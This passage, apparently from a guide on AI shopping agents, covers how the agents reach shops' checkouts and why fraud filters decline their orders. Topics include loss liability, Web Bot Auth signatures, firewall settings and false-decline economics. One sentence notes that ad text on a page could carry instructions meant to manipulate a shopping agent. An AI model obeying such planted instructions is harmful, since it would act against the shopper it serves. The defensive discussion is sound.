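Wagman wants the industry to decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. If users could delegate whole trips, and an agent booked the wrong weekend on one trip in 1,000 at a cost of $2,800, the average loss would be $2.80 per trip. If OpenAI could catch nearly all of these errors with a ten-cent second check, it should run the check, and having to pay for the errors would give it a good reason to.

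But who can most easily prevent a mistake depends on the mistake. A parent can check the dates on an approval screen in five seconds. The agent can look up the distance to the beach more easily than the parent can, and the airline only has to state clearly that bags are no longer included. One holiday could therefore produce three different answers, and working them out might cost more than the hotel. A rule that always made OpenAI pay would be simpler, but users would have less reason to write careful instructions, and some would blame the agent for purchases they no longer wanted.

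Wagman cites the chip-card liability shift as the precedent. The big card networks introduced it for most US shops in October 2015. From then on, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a till that couldn't read chips, the shop generally bore the loss instead of the card issuer. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals.

That rule worked partly because it was easy to see whether a terminal could read a chip. It is harder to check whether an agent used good judgement in choosing a hotel. A similar rule would work better for records and disclosures. It could make the agent's provider bear the loss if it can't produce the user's instructions, and the merchant if it never showed the refund terms. This would settle the dispute over the bags, but not the one over whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach is too far away.

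Wagman also mentions product liability law, which allocates losses from defective products along the supply chain. It is a less promising model for shopping because in the US it mainly covers injuries and damage to other property. A family that only lost money on a disappointing holiday would usually need to bring a contract claim.

Goodwin focuses on preventing disputes. It suggests that agents pause for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual, and warn users about unfavourable terms before paying. A warning that the tickets were non-refundable would have made the parents look at the flights more closely. But Goodwin concedes that requiring users to review and accept the terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive.

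Wagman doubts that the companies writing the standards will solve this themselves, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. But the card networks did impose the chip-card shift through their own rules, and they could probably impose a similar rule on agents' providers, which need the networks' tokens to pay. However, the chip rule divided losses between banks and shops, while the loss from the holiday falls on a family, which has no say in the networks' rules.

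## How a business lets agents reach its checkout

If a shop's website blocks Nora's dot, the shop loses a $129.40 order and may never find out that she wanted the grinder. OpenAI published the Commerce Partner Playbook, a guide to help businesses avoid this, on the day it launched Wallet. Pogorelec expects merchants to do most of the adjusting, because a retailer that has set up its website to block automated checkouts now has to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones.

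### What the playbook asks of a shop

Press reports describe four jobs in the playbook:

1. Let OpenAI's agents through the firewall or the content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers that stands between a website and its visitors and delivers its pages quickly. The playbook asks shops to do this with Web Bot Auth, which lets a site verify who operates an automated visitor.
2. Upload a product feed, so that ChatGPT has current prices and stock.
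3. Set up a business profile in ChatGPT.
4. Work with payment and risk providers so that they recognise agents' orders.

A business needs only two of these to take a Wallet payment. OpenAI says in its announcement that websites "need to ensure agents are not inadvertently blocked" and that payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate agent purchases. A dot can buy from a shop that has neither a feed nor a profile.

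Even with the firewall, letting agents reach the checkout matters more than how the business does it. A small shop that hasn't set up bot protection may have nothing to change, although its hosting company could have turned some on without the owner noticing.

The fourth job, getting an order past the fraud filter, is separate from getting the agent to the payment page. Constantin reports that OpenAI is working on it with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. A shop that uses one of them should ask that company what it already does for ChatGPT orders.

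#### Product feeds

According to OpenAI's July documentation, only approved partners could upload product feeds, and merchants had to apply through a form. Merchants on Shopify don't need to apply, because Shopify passes on their product data.

Besides the daily upload of the whole catalogue, OpenAI recommends sending changes through its API, so that a shop can mark a product as out of stock as soon as the last one sells. A shop with a small catalogue can send everything through the API. Shops can send promotions only through the API.

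Each version of a product needs its own entry. If the grinder comes in black and silver, both entries share a product ID, but each has its own variant ID, price and availability. Without separate entries, ChatGPT may offer Nora a silver grinder when only black ones are left.

OpenAI bans some legal products from feeds, including alcohol, nicotine and prescription-only medicines. A wine shop therefore can't use a feed, even if a dot can reach its website.

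#### Business profiles

OpenAI opened its Business Hub on November 10, three days before Wallet. According to Fudge's *How to Get Your Shopify Store to Show Up in ChatGPT*, a store must verify that it owns its website and then pass an identity check by a company called Persona. It can then edit its profile and see how often ChatGPT refers to its site. Eligible US stores can also publish a "Business Agent" that answers shoppers' questions.

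A profile doesn't change which of the store's products can appear in ChatGPT, so it's the easiest of the four jobs to put off.

### How a bot firewall sorts visitors

A bot firewall checks each request before the shop's own software responds. It scores the request, typically based on where it comes from, how fast the visitor moves, whether the browser behaves like a normal one, and the browser name sent with the request. Depending on the score and the shop's settings, the firewall lets the visitor in, shows a test such as a CAPTCHA, or blocks the request.

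Several of these clues count against Nora's dot. It runs on a cloud computer, so its requests come from a data centre, like those of many bots that copy prices or test stolen cards. It may also open five product pages in the time Nora would need for one. The firewall cannot detect that a customer with a good credit card is waiting for the result.

Suppose thieves used the grinder shop's checkout last year to test thousands of stolen card numbers. The shop added a rule that blocks all automated visitors from the payment page. The attacks stopped, and nobody has reviewed the rule since. This November, Nora's dot can read the product page and fill the cart, but the old rule stops it from paying.

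The older ways of making an exception don't work well. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, the introductory part of its guide for shops, goes through them:

| Method | Why it falls short for agents |
|---|---|
| A list of trusted IP addresses | Agents run on cloud computers whose addresses change often |
| The User-Agent, a line of text in which a browser names itself | Anyone can fake it |
| Looking up which domain an IP address belongs to | Slow and unreliable |
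| CAPTCHAs | They stop wanted agents as well as unwanted bots |

A shop that has admitted OpenAI's crawlers may also wrongly believe that it has admitted OpenAI's purchasing agents. The crawlers only read pages so that ChatGPT can use them in search results and ads. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI suggests admitting crawlers by their User-Agent, the text a program sends to identify itself. That is reasonable for public pages, where the worst outcome is that a stranger reads them, but it protects a checkout poorly because a card thief can also put "ChatGPT" in the User-Agent.

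### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces the visitor's claim about its name with a digital signature. It uses the same kind of key pair as the coffee mandate, except that the keys belong to OpenAI and not to Nora. When a dot opens the grinder's page, the exchange should go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI has created a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed address on the ChatGPT website.
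2. OpenAI's software takes the main parts of the request, such as the shop's domain and the page's path. It adds the time, an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. It signs all this with the private key.
3. The request travels to the shop with three extra lines, called headers. "Signature" contains the signature itself, "Signature-Input" lists what it covers, and "Signature-Agent" gives the ChatGPT website as the place to find the public key.
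4. The shop's firewall fetches the public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the request hasn't expired and that it hasn't seen the nonce before.
5. The firewall applies the shop's own rule for ChatGPT, which may be to admit it everywhere, only on product pages, or nowhere.

If someone intercepts the request and changes its path to the payment page instead of the grinder, the signature no longer matches. If they resend it unchanged, the business can detect the replay from the repeated nonce.

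A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing Web Bot Auth since October 2025 and hasn't yet finished the standard. Mastercard lists Cloudflare, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Akamai, Vercel and GoDaddy among Web Bot Auth's backers.

#### Two ways to get the check wrong

Most shops can leave the check to their CDN. A shop that writes its own check has to be careful with the details, because a correct ChatGPT request could easily fail it, as Mastercard's guide shows.

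Each signature carries a tag that describes its purpose. ChatGPT uses the general tag "web-bot-auth", while agents in the card networks' programmes use their own tags. The first sample program in the guide accepts only Visa's two tags, so a shop that copied it would not recognise ChatGPT or agents that use Mastercard's tag, although the guide says elsewhere that shops should also check for the general tag.

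The other trap is the expiry time. Mastercard tells shops to block a request if its signature is valid for more than eight minutes. This limits how long a firewall has to store each nonce to stop somebody from reusing the request. But the ChatGPT request that Mastercard prints as an example is valid for an hour, from 13:01:38 to 14:01:38 UTC on August 1, 2025, so the rule would block it.

OpenAI may have shortened the period since then, so a shop that checks signatures itself should look at a recent request before setting a limit.

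### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature is strong evidence that OpenAI's software sent this request to this shop within the stated period. That's usually enough for a firewall, which only has to allow or block access to a page.

The signature is not evidence that Nora approved the order. In Mastercard's example, it covers the shop's domain, the path, the type of request and the Signature-Agent header. It doesn't cover the contents of the form, where the dot would enter the quantity, the address and the payment token. Most of the requests also happen before Nora sees an approval screen.

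The signature doesn't identify the customer. Any ChatGPT user's agent, including a thief's, can send requests with an equally valid signature. A shop that lets ChatGPT's agent through its firewall should therefore keep its normal fraud checks.

To confirm that Visa or Mastercard has certified an agent, a shop has to find the agent's key in a card network's directory. Checking the agent's signature against OpenAI's own key isn't enough.

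Evidence that the customer approved the purchase has to come from another source. In March, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a system developed with Google that creates a signed record linking the customer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. Shops, card issuers and people who settle disputes each see only the parts they need. The system is still at version 0.1, according to Mastercard, so few shops can count on receiving these records soon.

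### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signed requests as Web Bot Auth and adds two things that matter to a shop.

Visa, the card network, has to approve an agent before it can take part, and the agent has to meet Visa's requirements. Visa has separate tags for browsing and paying, so a shop can let an agent read its catalogue but require the payment tag at the checkout.

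Unlike a plain ChatGPT signature, Visa's protocol can also identify the customer to the shop. The agent can send a signed identity token from Visa, together with details such as the customer's device, location or loyalty number. This information carries the same nonce as the signed request, so a thief can't attach it to a different request. The grinder shop could use it to recognise Nora as a returning customer and give her the member's price.

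Mastercard's programme has its own tag and identity token, which work much like Visa's. It isn't clear whether dots already use either network's version. The ChatGPT request in Mastercard's guide has the general tag, but it is older than OpenAI's partnership with Visa. A shop that wants Wallet orders should accept both kinds for now.

### Cloudflare's PACT

In June, Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest content delivery networks, presented PACT, a protocol for establishing trust in AI agents "on Cloudflare's network" (Montti, 2026). Montti reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and several browser makers support it.

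Those last words mean that PACT may at first do little for a shop that uses another company's firewall. Web Bot Auth isn't tied to one company in this way. PACT could still become important because its backers, including Google, Shopify and the browser makers, together control much of the software that shoppers and shops use. But OpenAI's instructions to website owners rely on Web Bot Auth and don't mention PACT, so a shop that only wants to admit ChatGPT doesn't have to wait for PACT.

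### Settings for the main firewalls

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives instructions for four companies. All four verify ChatGPT's signatures automatically, but most still need the shop to change a setting.

| Company | What it calls the agent | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Add the agent to a custom bot category and set that category to "Allow" |
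| Cloudflare | ChatGPT Operator, detection ID 129220581 | Create a firewall rule that lets requests with this ID through |
| HUMAN | ChatGPT Agent | Turn on the rule for this agent and choose "Allow" |
| Vercel | ChatGPT Agent | Nothing |

OpenAI has renamed its agents more than once, and Cloudflare still lists their current traffic under Operator, the name of an early agent that used a browser. A shop owner who searches Cloudflare's dashboard for "dot" or "Wallet" may therefore conclude that Cloudflare doesn't support them.

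Mastercard also lists Fastly among the CDNs that can check Web Bot Auth. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, and Akamai also supports it. A business that uses another provider can ask whether its firewall recognises Visa's tags or whether it has to add Visa's list of public keys itself.

OpenAI wrote these instructions before Wallet, for the browser that ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud, and they don't mention dots. The playbook's request for Web Bot Auth suggests that dots sign their requests too, but a shop can't be sure that dots appear under the same name until it has seen a request from one in its logs.

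HUMAN's AgenticTrust product lets shops set separate permissions for what an agent may do. When OpenAI wrote the instructions, the cloud browser could neither sign in to websites nor complete payments, so a shop could have refused it permission to pay without losing a sale. Any shop that did so should now review that setting.

#### Agents without a signature

Some customers run their own open-source agents, such as OpenClaw. These agents don't carry a card network's credentials, and many have no signature. Mastercard advises shops not to block them for that reason alone, but to apply the normal checks for online payments.

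This advice is sensible for a shop that sells coffee grinders, but harder to follow for one that sells concert tickets or rare trainers, because people use bots to buy up the stock. Such a shop might let unsigned agents view its product pages but not use its checkout.

### Obstacles past the firewall

An agent that gets into a shop may still fail to buy anything. Agents perceive a page in different ways, and Mastercard advises shops to support all of these ways. Some agents take a screenshot and work out where to click, some read the page's HTML, and others use the browser's accessibility tree, a simplified list of the page's buttons and fields that blind people's screen readers also use. In that list, a checkout might consist of a text field called "Email Address", a menu called "Country" and a button called "Place Order".

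An agent that relies on the list can miss anything that isn't on it. If a shop builds its own delivery calendar without naming the parts, for example, the agent may not know that it can choose a date there. Ordinary HTML fields and menus with clear labels work better. Shops can also mark each field with a standard term, such as "postal-code" or "cc-csc" for the card's security code, so the agent doesn't have to guess what belongs in it. These changes are cheap and also help disabled customers.

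Pop-ups hinder agents by covering the page or moving the focus away from it. Advertisements do the same, and their text could contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent. Mastercard therefore suggests showing verified agents a version of the page without ads. This may be worthwhile for a large retailer, but a small shop would have to maintain a second version, and if prices differed between the two, that would be a worse problem than the ads.

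#### Accounts and saved cards

If a shop makes customers open an account before they can pay, the dot has to choose a password and probably confirm an email address. It may not have access to Nora's inbox, in which case she would have to confirm the address herself. The simplest fix is to let people check out as guests.

Signing in to an existing account causes a different problem. If Nora has a card saved there, the checkout may hide the form for a new one. According to Mastercard, agents in the networks' programmes aren't allowed to use saved cards, because the issuer then couldn't tell that an agent had made the purchase. The shop doesn't enforce this rule, but it has to make sure that an agent can still enter a payment token when the customer has a card on file.

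#### One-time codes

3-D Secure, the card issuer's extra identity check, usually fails when an agent checks out, because the agent can't supply the code or confirmation. A newer version can instead send a message to the cardholder's banking app while the agent waits. This would suit Wallet well, but not every bank supports it yet.

Mastercard recommends that shops skip the 3-D Secure check for verified agents, or at least not reject an order just because the check failed. That will save some sales, but it also exposes shops to fraud losses, which Mastercard says little about in its guide. When the check succeeds, the card issuer generally becomes liable for fraud, so a shop that skips it will normally bear the loss itself. That risk is small for a $20 bag of coffee, but a jeweller may prefer to lose the order.

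#### Unclear stock and delivery dates

Nora wants her grinder by Friday. If the dot orders on Tuesday and the page promises delivery in "3–5 business days", the parcel could arrive on Friday or not until the following Tuesday. A careful dot would buy elsewhere, while a less careful one would risk a late delivery. A specific date, such as "Arrives by Friday, December 11", would let the dot confirm that the grinder is due in time.

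Contradictory data does similar damage. Many product pages contain a hidden block of structured data for search engines and other software. If the price there is $109.00 but the visible page shows $115.00, an agent may treat the listing as unreliable. Mastercard also warns about stock levels that lag behind the website and return periods that differ between the policy page and the checkout.

Dubey (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents and Your WooCommerce Store*, writes that most of the work of preparing a shop for agents isn't specific to AI. It consists of keeping prices and stock accurate, stating policies in plain text, and making sure the checkout behaves the same way every time. WooCommerce is widely used software for small online shops, whose owners often do this work themselves. Many would benefit from it even without any purchases by agents.

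### Tests at checkouts

*Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports on tests in which the software-testing company QAwerk found that shops' checkouts, product data and refund processes weren't ready for agents that work at machine speed. QAwerk sells testing, so it has an interest in finding faults, but Mastercard warns about the same areas.

Jarboe also reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify have grown 15-fold. This doesn't contradict QAwerk's result, because many of those orders probably came from people who found a product through an AI and then paid for it themselves. These customers can get past obstacles that may stop an agent, such as a pop-up or a code sent to a phone.

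Getting the right product into a cart seems to be the easier part. Most attempts in the pizza test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues succeeded, but the task didn't include paying, so a shop can learn little from it about its own payment page.

### WebMCP

WebMCP could remove many of these obstacles by letting a page offer agents a set of named actions. Without it, Nora's dot has to find the delivery calendar, work out how to open it and click the right square. If the page offered an action such as "choose delivery date", the dot would only have to supply "December 11".

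According to PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026), the actions can include finding products, checking which options are available, changing the cart, and starting and completing a checkout. PayPal is building support for the last step, and customers will still approve the payment inside PayPal.

The proposed standard, WebMCP, has spread quickly among shop platforms. Besides Shopify, almost 100,000 websites on Commerce.com offer these actions, as Cloudflare (2026) reported in October. Cloudflare turned them on for all the stores at once but left each merchant in control. A shop owner on such a platform may therefore have WebMCP without writing any code.

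Browsers have to support it too. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are adding it to theirs, and the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app already has it. But a dot may not benefit yet, because it works on its own computer in the cloud. Until that is clearer, a shop still has reason to maintain its ordinary forms.

WebMCP also doesn't replace the firewall settings, because its actions are part of the page and an agent that can't load the page can't use them. A shop has to consider its commerce API too, the part of its system that handles carts and orders behind the visible pages. *Salesforce Puts the Commerce API Behind the Edge* (2026) reports that bots increasingly skip the pages and call this API directly, and describes how shops on Salesforce's platform can protect it. If a shop protects the API without making an exception for wanted agents, the dot may see a normal product page on which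 the "Add to cart" button does nothing.

### A test sequence for a shop

The best way to find out whether a dot can buy something is to let one try. The shop needs a cheap product that is in stock and a colleague or customer with access to Wallet. The tester should have the dot do one step at a time and write down the time of each, so that the shop can find it in its logs. If the dot does everything in one go and the purchase fails, the shop won't know which step caused the failure.

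1. Ask the dot to open the product page.
2. Ask it for the price, the stock, the delivery date and the return terms, and compare its answers with the shop's own records.
3. Have it put one item in the cart, then change the quantity to two and back to one.
4. Have it go through the checkout as a guest until the approval request appears.
5. Approve the order and check that exactly one order arrives.
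6. Cancel the order or return the product, and check that the refund reaches the card.
7. Have a developer send a request that has "ChatGPT" in its User-Agent but no signature. The firewall should not treat it as a verified agent.

A business should be able to find where a failure happened by reading the logs of its firewall, shop software and payment provider together. Web servers answer each request with a status code, and the most useful here are 200 (success), 403 (forbidden) and 429 (too many requests).

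| Step | What the logs show when it fails | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Open the page | A 403 or a CAPTCHA in the firewall's log, and nothing in the shop's own | The firewall blocks the agent |
| Open the page | The agent's request arrives without its signature headers | Another server on the way has removed them |
| Read the details | Only 200s, but the dot gives a wrong price or date | Contradictory or vague product data |
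| Fill the cart | A 200 for the page, then a 403 or 429 for the cart request | The API has its own, stricter rule, or the agent works too fast for the limit |
| Fill the cart | A 200 for the page and no cart request at all | A pop-up covers the button, or the agent can't identify it |
| Check out | Repeated visits to the sign-in page, or the same form error several times | Forced account creation, or a badly labelled field |
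| Pay | An unfinished 3-D Secure check | The issuer asked for a code that the dot couldn't supply |
| Pay | An order on hold, or a decline from the provider | The fraud filter or the issuer refused it |
| Pay | Two identical orders | The dot tried again, and the shop didn't recognise the duplicate |
| Refund | An order that staff can't find by the customer's card number | The receipt has the token's last four digits |
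| Fake agent | The firewall lists the unsigned request as a verified agent | A rule trusts the User-Agent instead of the signature |

In many cases, a signature is missing because the request passed through several servers, as is common on large websites, and one of them deleted headers it didn't recognize. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice is to make sure that none of the three signature headers is removed along the way. Otherwise, a shop with the right firewall rule can still block every dot, because the rule has no signature to check.

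The shop should repeat the test after changing its checkout or its firewall rules, and ideally before busy periods such as Black Friday, when many retailers tighten their limits on automated traffic.

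## Why fraud filters decline agent purchases

Even if Nora's dot gets past the shop's firewall, fills the cart and enters a valid payment token, the shop may decline the order because it looks like fraud. OpenAI expects this to happen to some legitimate purchases, and its playbook for businesses covers how to reduce such "unnecessary declines", according to Newsroom America.

### How a filter scores an order

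A fraud filter estimates whether the person paying is allowed to use the card. It can't observe that person directly, so it combines information about the device, location, customer behaviour, account, addresses and card.

Filters recognise a device by combining dozens of details about its browser and network into an ID, as Transmit Security's *Blinded by the AI Agent* (2025) describes. The ID helps a shop recognise a returning customer, or notice that ten orders under different names came from one computer. The IP address gives an approximate location and often shows whether the connection belongs to a home, a data centre or a VPN, a service that hides where a user is.

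Behaviour includes how long the customer browses, how the mouse moves, and whether they type or paste the card number. The account may show earlier orders and chargebacks. The filter also compares the delivery address with the billing address. In the US, the issuer can check the billing address against its records and send the result when it approves or declines the payment. The card data include the issuer's country and whether the shop has received the number before.

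Some filters add up points under fixed rules, while others use a model trained on past orders to estimate the probability of fraud. Suppose the grinder shop's filter uses points. It accepts orders below 50 points, holds those from 50 to 79 for a person to check, and declines the rest.

| Clue | Nora on her laptop | Nora's dot | A card thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Known laptop: 0 | Unknown cloud computer: 20 | Unknown cloud computer: 20 |
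| Location | Her home town: 0 | Data centre in another state: 15 | Data centre in another state: 15 |
| Behaviour | Six minutes on the site: 0 | 40 seconds, no mouse movement: 15 | 40 seconds, no mouse movement: 15 |
| Account history | Two earlier orders: 0 | Guest checkout: 5 | Guest checkout: 5 |
| Address match | Delivery to the billing address: 0 | Delivery to the billing address: 0 | Delivery somewhere else: 25 |
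| Card data | Number used before: 0 | New number: 10 | New number: 10 |
| **Total** | **0, accepted** | **65, held** | **90, declined** |

The dot gets the same points as the thief for everything except the address. If Nora sends the grinder to her sister as a present, the dot scores 90 too, and the filter declines the order.

### Why honest agents resemble attackers

The token adds to the problem because its number is new to the filter, even if Nora has bought from this shop with her Visa card for years. If 20 Wallet users order from the shop on the same afternoon, the filter receives 20 orders from similar cloud computers, each with a new card number, a pattern very similar to that of thieves testing stolen cards.

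ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* lists signs of criminal agents, but several also fit an honest dot, which may run on a virtual machine, shop at odd hours and act identically to other dots at the same moment. Two other signs, ignoring the price and making many attempts with few successes, are more useful because an honest dot usually compares prices and most of its payments should go through.

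Signifyd, one of the fraud-prevention companies that OpenAI works with, warns that fraud committed through agents can look "too clean", with no retries or failed payments, so a smooth checkout doesn't rule out fraud. Agents also don't show the hesitation and mouse movements of a human shopper, which leaves Signifyd's filters with less evidence for either approving or declining a purchase.

A fraud model trained on past orders probably treats agents' purchases as suspicious, because until recently a 40-second purchase from a data centre usually came from a bot. Correcting this requires many examples of legitimate agent orders. These take time to collect because a shop can't be fairly sure an order was legitimate until weeks or months have passed without a chargeback.

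### Where an order can fail

Four parties can stop Nora's order, and the shop's error message may be the same for several of them.

| Who stops the order | What Nora notices | What the shop can find |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own filter | An error or a request for another card, usually with no charge in her bank's app | A score, and often a reason, in its fraud software |
| The payment provider | The same error, or an identity check that her dot can't complete | A blocked payment in the provider's dashboard |
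| The issuer | A declined card, and perhaps a message from her bank asking whether the purchase was hers | A decline code, which may be as vague as "do not honour" |
| An employee who reviews the order later | A confirmation and a pending charge, then a cancellation hours or days later | An order on hold in the review queue |

Nora's banking app is the best place for her to look. If it shows neither a pending charge nor a declined payment, the order probably never reached her bank. Some shops run their filter after the bank has approved the payment, so that they can use the result of the bank's address check. Nora may then see a pending charge even though the shop refused the order immediately.

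If the bank asks a customer whether a declined purchase was hers, she can say yes and try again. In September, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). Banks also worry about customers who claim they never authorised an agent's purchase (WCCB Charlotte, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*).

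A late cancellation is the most annoying failure for Nora, because she thinks the grinder is on its way and stops looking for another. The review can also go wrong if an employee phones to check her card number and mistakes the token's different last digits for proof of fraud.

Repeated attempts look like card testing, so Nora shouldn't let the dot keep retrying. If the shop's filter stopped the order, she has a better chance of getting the grinder by buying it herself on her own laptop, because that changes most of the clues.

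### What a false decline costs

A false decline is a filter's rejection of a legitimate order. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 agent orders of $100 each, and 1 per cent of them are fraudulent. The shop earns $30 on a legitimate order and loses $90 on a fraudulent one ($70 for the goods and delivery and $20 for handling the dispute). Its filter stops 90 per cent of the fraudulent orders but also 5 per cent of the legitimate ones.

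The filter blocks 90 of the 100 bad orders, which saves the shop 90 × $90 = $8,100. It also blocks 5 per cent of the 9,900 good orders, or 495, so the shop loses 495 × $30 = $14,850. The shop ends up $6,750 worse off than if it had accepted every order.

The filter loses money if it blocks more than 270 good orders ($8,100 ÷ $30), a false-decline rate of about 2.7 per cent.

With the same numbers, the shop should refuse an order only if the chance of fraud is above 25 per cent. At exactly 25 per cent, it can expect to lose 0.25 × $90 = $22.50 to fraud and earn 0.75 × $30 = $22.50 from an honest sale. In the example, only 90 of the 585 blocked orders, about 15 per cent, were fraudulent, so the filter is too strict.

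The answer depends heavily on how common fraud is. This table keeps the false-decline rate at 5 per cent and changes only the fraud rate:

| Fraud rate | Losses avoided | Margin forgone | Result for the shop | Break-even false-decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4,050 | $14,925 | −$10,875 | 1.4% |
| 1% | $8,100 | $14,850 | −$6,750 | 2.7% |
| 2% | $16,200 | $14,700 | +$1,500 | 5.5% |
| 3% | $24,300 | $14,550 | +$9,750 | 8.4% |

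The filter starts to pay for itself at a fraud rate of about 1.8 per cent.

Profit margins matter just as much. A shop that earns only $5 on a $100 order might lose $115 on a fraudulent one ($95 for the goods and $20 for the dispute). At a fraud rate of 1 per cent, the same filter would save it $10,350 and cost it $2,475. A strict filter therefore makes more sense for low-margin goods, such as games consoles, than for higher-margin goods, such as coffee grinders.

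The example leaves out how customers and thieves react. If half of the refused customers came back and bought the product themselves, the first shop would forgo only $7,425, and its filter would leave it $675 better off. Each customer who never returned would cost it more than one sale. If a shop switched off its filter, thieves would soon push its fraud rate above 1 per cent, so the calculation is a better guide to adjusting a filter than to removing it.

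#### How to find the false declines

A shop can easily count its chargebacks, but it can't normally tell how many of the orders it refused were legitimate. It can estimate this by accepting a random sample of the orders it would otherwise refuse. If the shop in the example accepted 40 of its 585, it could expect about six to be fraudulent and 34 to be legitimate. It would lose about $540 on the fraudulent orders and earn about $1,020 on the legitimate ones.

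After a few months, a shop could use the chargebacks to estimate how often the filter had been wrong. An estimate from forty orders would be rough, but better than a guess. A shop with expensive goods could limit the sample to its cheaper orders.

### What the 2026 figures measure

A shop needs the fraud rate among its agent orders for its own calculation. The figures that fraud-prevention companies publish about agents are a poor substitute because many of them measure visits or traffic instead of orders.

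Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, studied visits to banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September. It classified 77.4 per cent of AI agents' sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9 per cent of known bots' sessions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). The other 22.6 per cent of agents' sessions isn't a fraud rate for orders, because a session may be only a login or a registration.

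Arkose's results for one agent, Instinct, are the best evidence that filters misjudge honest agents. The way Instinct works made 96.8 per cent of its sessions look like a medium or high risk, but Arkose didn't link any of them to an attack. A filter that refused those sessions would have turned away nearly every Instinct user without stopping any known attack. Arkose may have missed some attacks, but probably not enough to justify refusing almost everyone.

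Fraud filters can't yet rely on signatures to recognise most agents. In 97.7 per cent of the legitimate sessions, the agent disclosed no verified identity. Meta's Muse, for example, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's agents are easier to recognise when they sign their requests with Web Bot Auth.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports the size of actual orders, but not how many were fraudulent, declined or charged back. Forter, which sells fraud prevention, put the average agent order this peak season at $218, against $98 for direct purchases. From September to November, 28 per cent of agent orders were over $200. A shop that checks every order above $200 by hand could therefore hold more than a quarter of its agent orders, even if it has no rule about agents.

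PYMNTS's *57% of Large Firms Report Bot or Agent Incidents or Losses* (2026) combines bots with agents and incidents with losses, so it can't show how much money firms lost because of agents alone.

Spreedly, whose software connects shops to payment providers, has figures on declines for all kinds of orders. Over the long Black Friday weekend of 2025, declines for suspected fraud were 31 per cent higher per day than on a typical November day, while payment attempts rose by only 20 per cent (Pincovski, 2026, *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*). The share of attempts declined for suspected fraud therefore rose by about 9 per cent (1.31 ÷ 1.20 = 1.09). The figures don't show whether this was because more thieves were at work or because the filters refused more honest customers.

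However, Riskified, another of OpenAI's fraud-prevention partners, found in data from 2025 that visitors sent by AI assistants were 2.3 times as risky as visitors from Google search at a large ticket seller, and 1.8 times as risky at an electronics shop. These visitors had followed a link from an AI, and many probably made their own purchases rather than having an agent buy for them. If agent orders were also 2.3 times as risky, the 1 per cent in the example would become 2.3 per cent, and the shop's filter would just about pay for itself.

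### What OpenAI's partners say they do

Pogorelec lists the four fraud-prevention companies and three payment providers working with OpenAI, but doesn't explain how each recognises a Wallet order. The companies' general statements about agents give some idea.

Forter says in *Future-Proofing Commerce for the Agentic AI Era* that it can distinguish different kinds of agent, such as ChatGPT researching products and an outside agent navigating a shop for a customer. It advises shops to judge the identity and intent behind an order instead of challenging every automated browser. Its holiday figures list "ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT Agent" separately but have no entry for dots, so it isn't clear where a Wallet order would appear.

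Riskified has built several tools for handling agent purchases. AI Agent Approve lets AI buyers and shops communicate with Riskified's system, according to PYMNTS's *Riskified and HUMAN Partner to Prevent Fraud by AI Shopping Agents*. Another tool, AI Agent Intelligence, shows a shop which orders came from agents. Since November, Spreedly's customers have been able to run it before they process a payment, and then approve the order, decline it or ask for more verification. They can also set their own rules for agents. In October, Riskified launched a tool that it says will show who is behind a personal assistant such as Muse (Riskified, 2026).

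Sardine's *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce* proposes three layers of checks. The shop or its provider verifies the user, then verifies the agent, and then assesses the order's risk. Sardine calls the second layer "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Checking the user and the agent separately makes sense because a thief can use a legitimate agent.

Signifyd cites the loss of the human session, so it presumably has to rely more on information an agent doesn't change, such as the delivery address and the customer's earlier orders.

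Stripe's fraud software, Radar, applies 3-D Secure only when an order looks unusual, which spares most people the extra check. Businesses have seen fraud fall by over 30 per cent on eligible payments, according to Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*. But if Radar flags a dot's behaviour as unusual, the extra check could stop the sale. Stripe therefore has to train Radar to recognise normal agent orders.

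Adyen and Checkout.com also offer fraud tools along with payment processing, but the only detail about them in the coverage of Wallet's launch is that they are working with OpenAI. Their customers may want to ask whether the fraud filter recognises ChatGPT's signature and whether it treats a new token as a new card.

#### Better data from OpenAI

OpenAI could help all seven companies by telling them more about the customer. In *Who owns the risk when AI pays?*, an article about OpenAI's earlier protocol, Riskified asks for the user's IP address, behaviour and device. If the invented filter recognised Nora's phone and home connection, her dot's score would fall from 65 to 30, and the shop would accept the order without a review.

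Nora might not want OpenAI to share all this, but the shop would get much of the same information if she visited its website herself. OpenAI could also send the information to the fraud-prevention company without giving it to the shop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol could already carry some of these details.

### Why shops have reason to be careful

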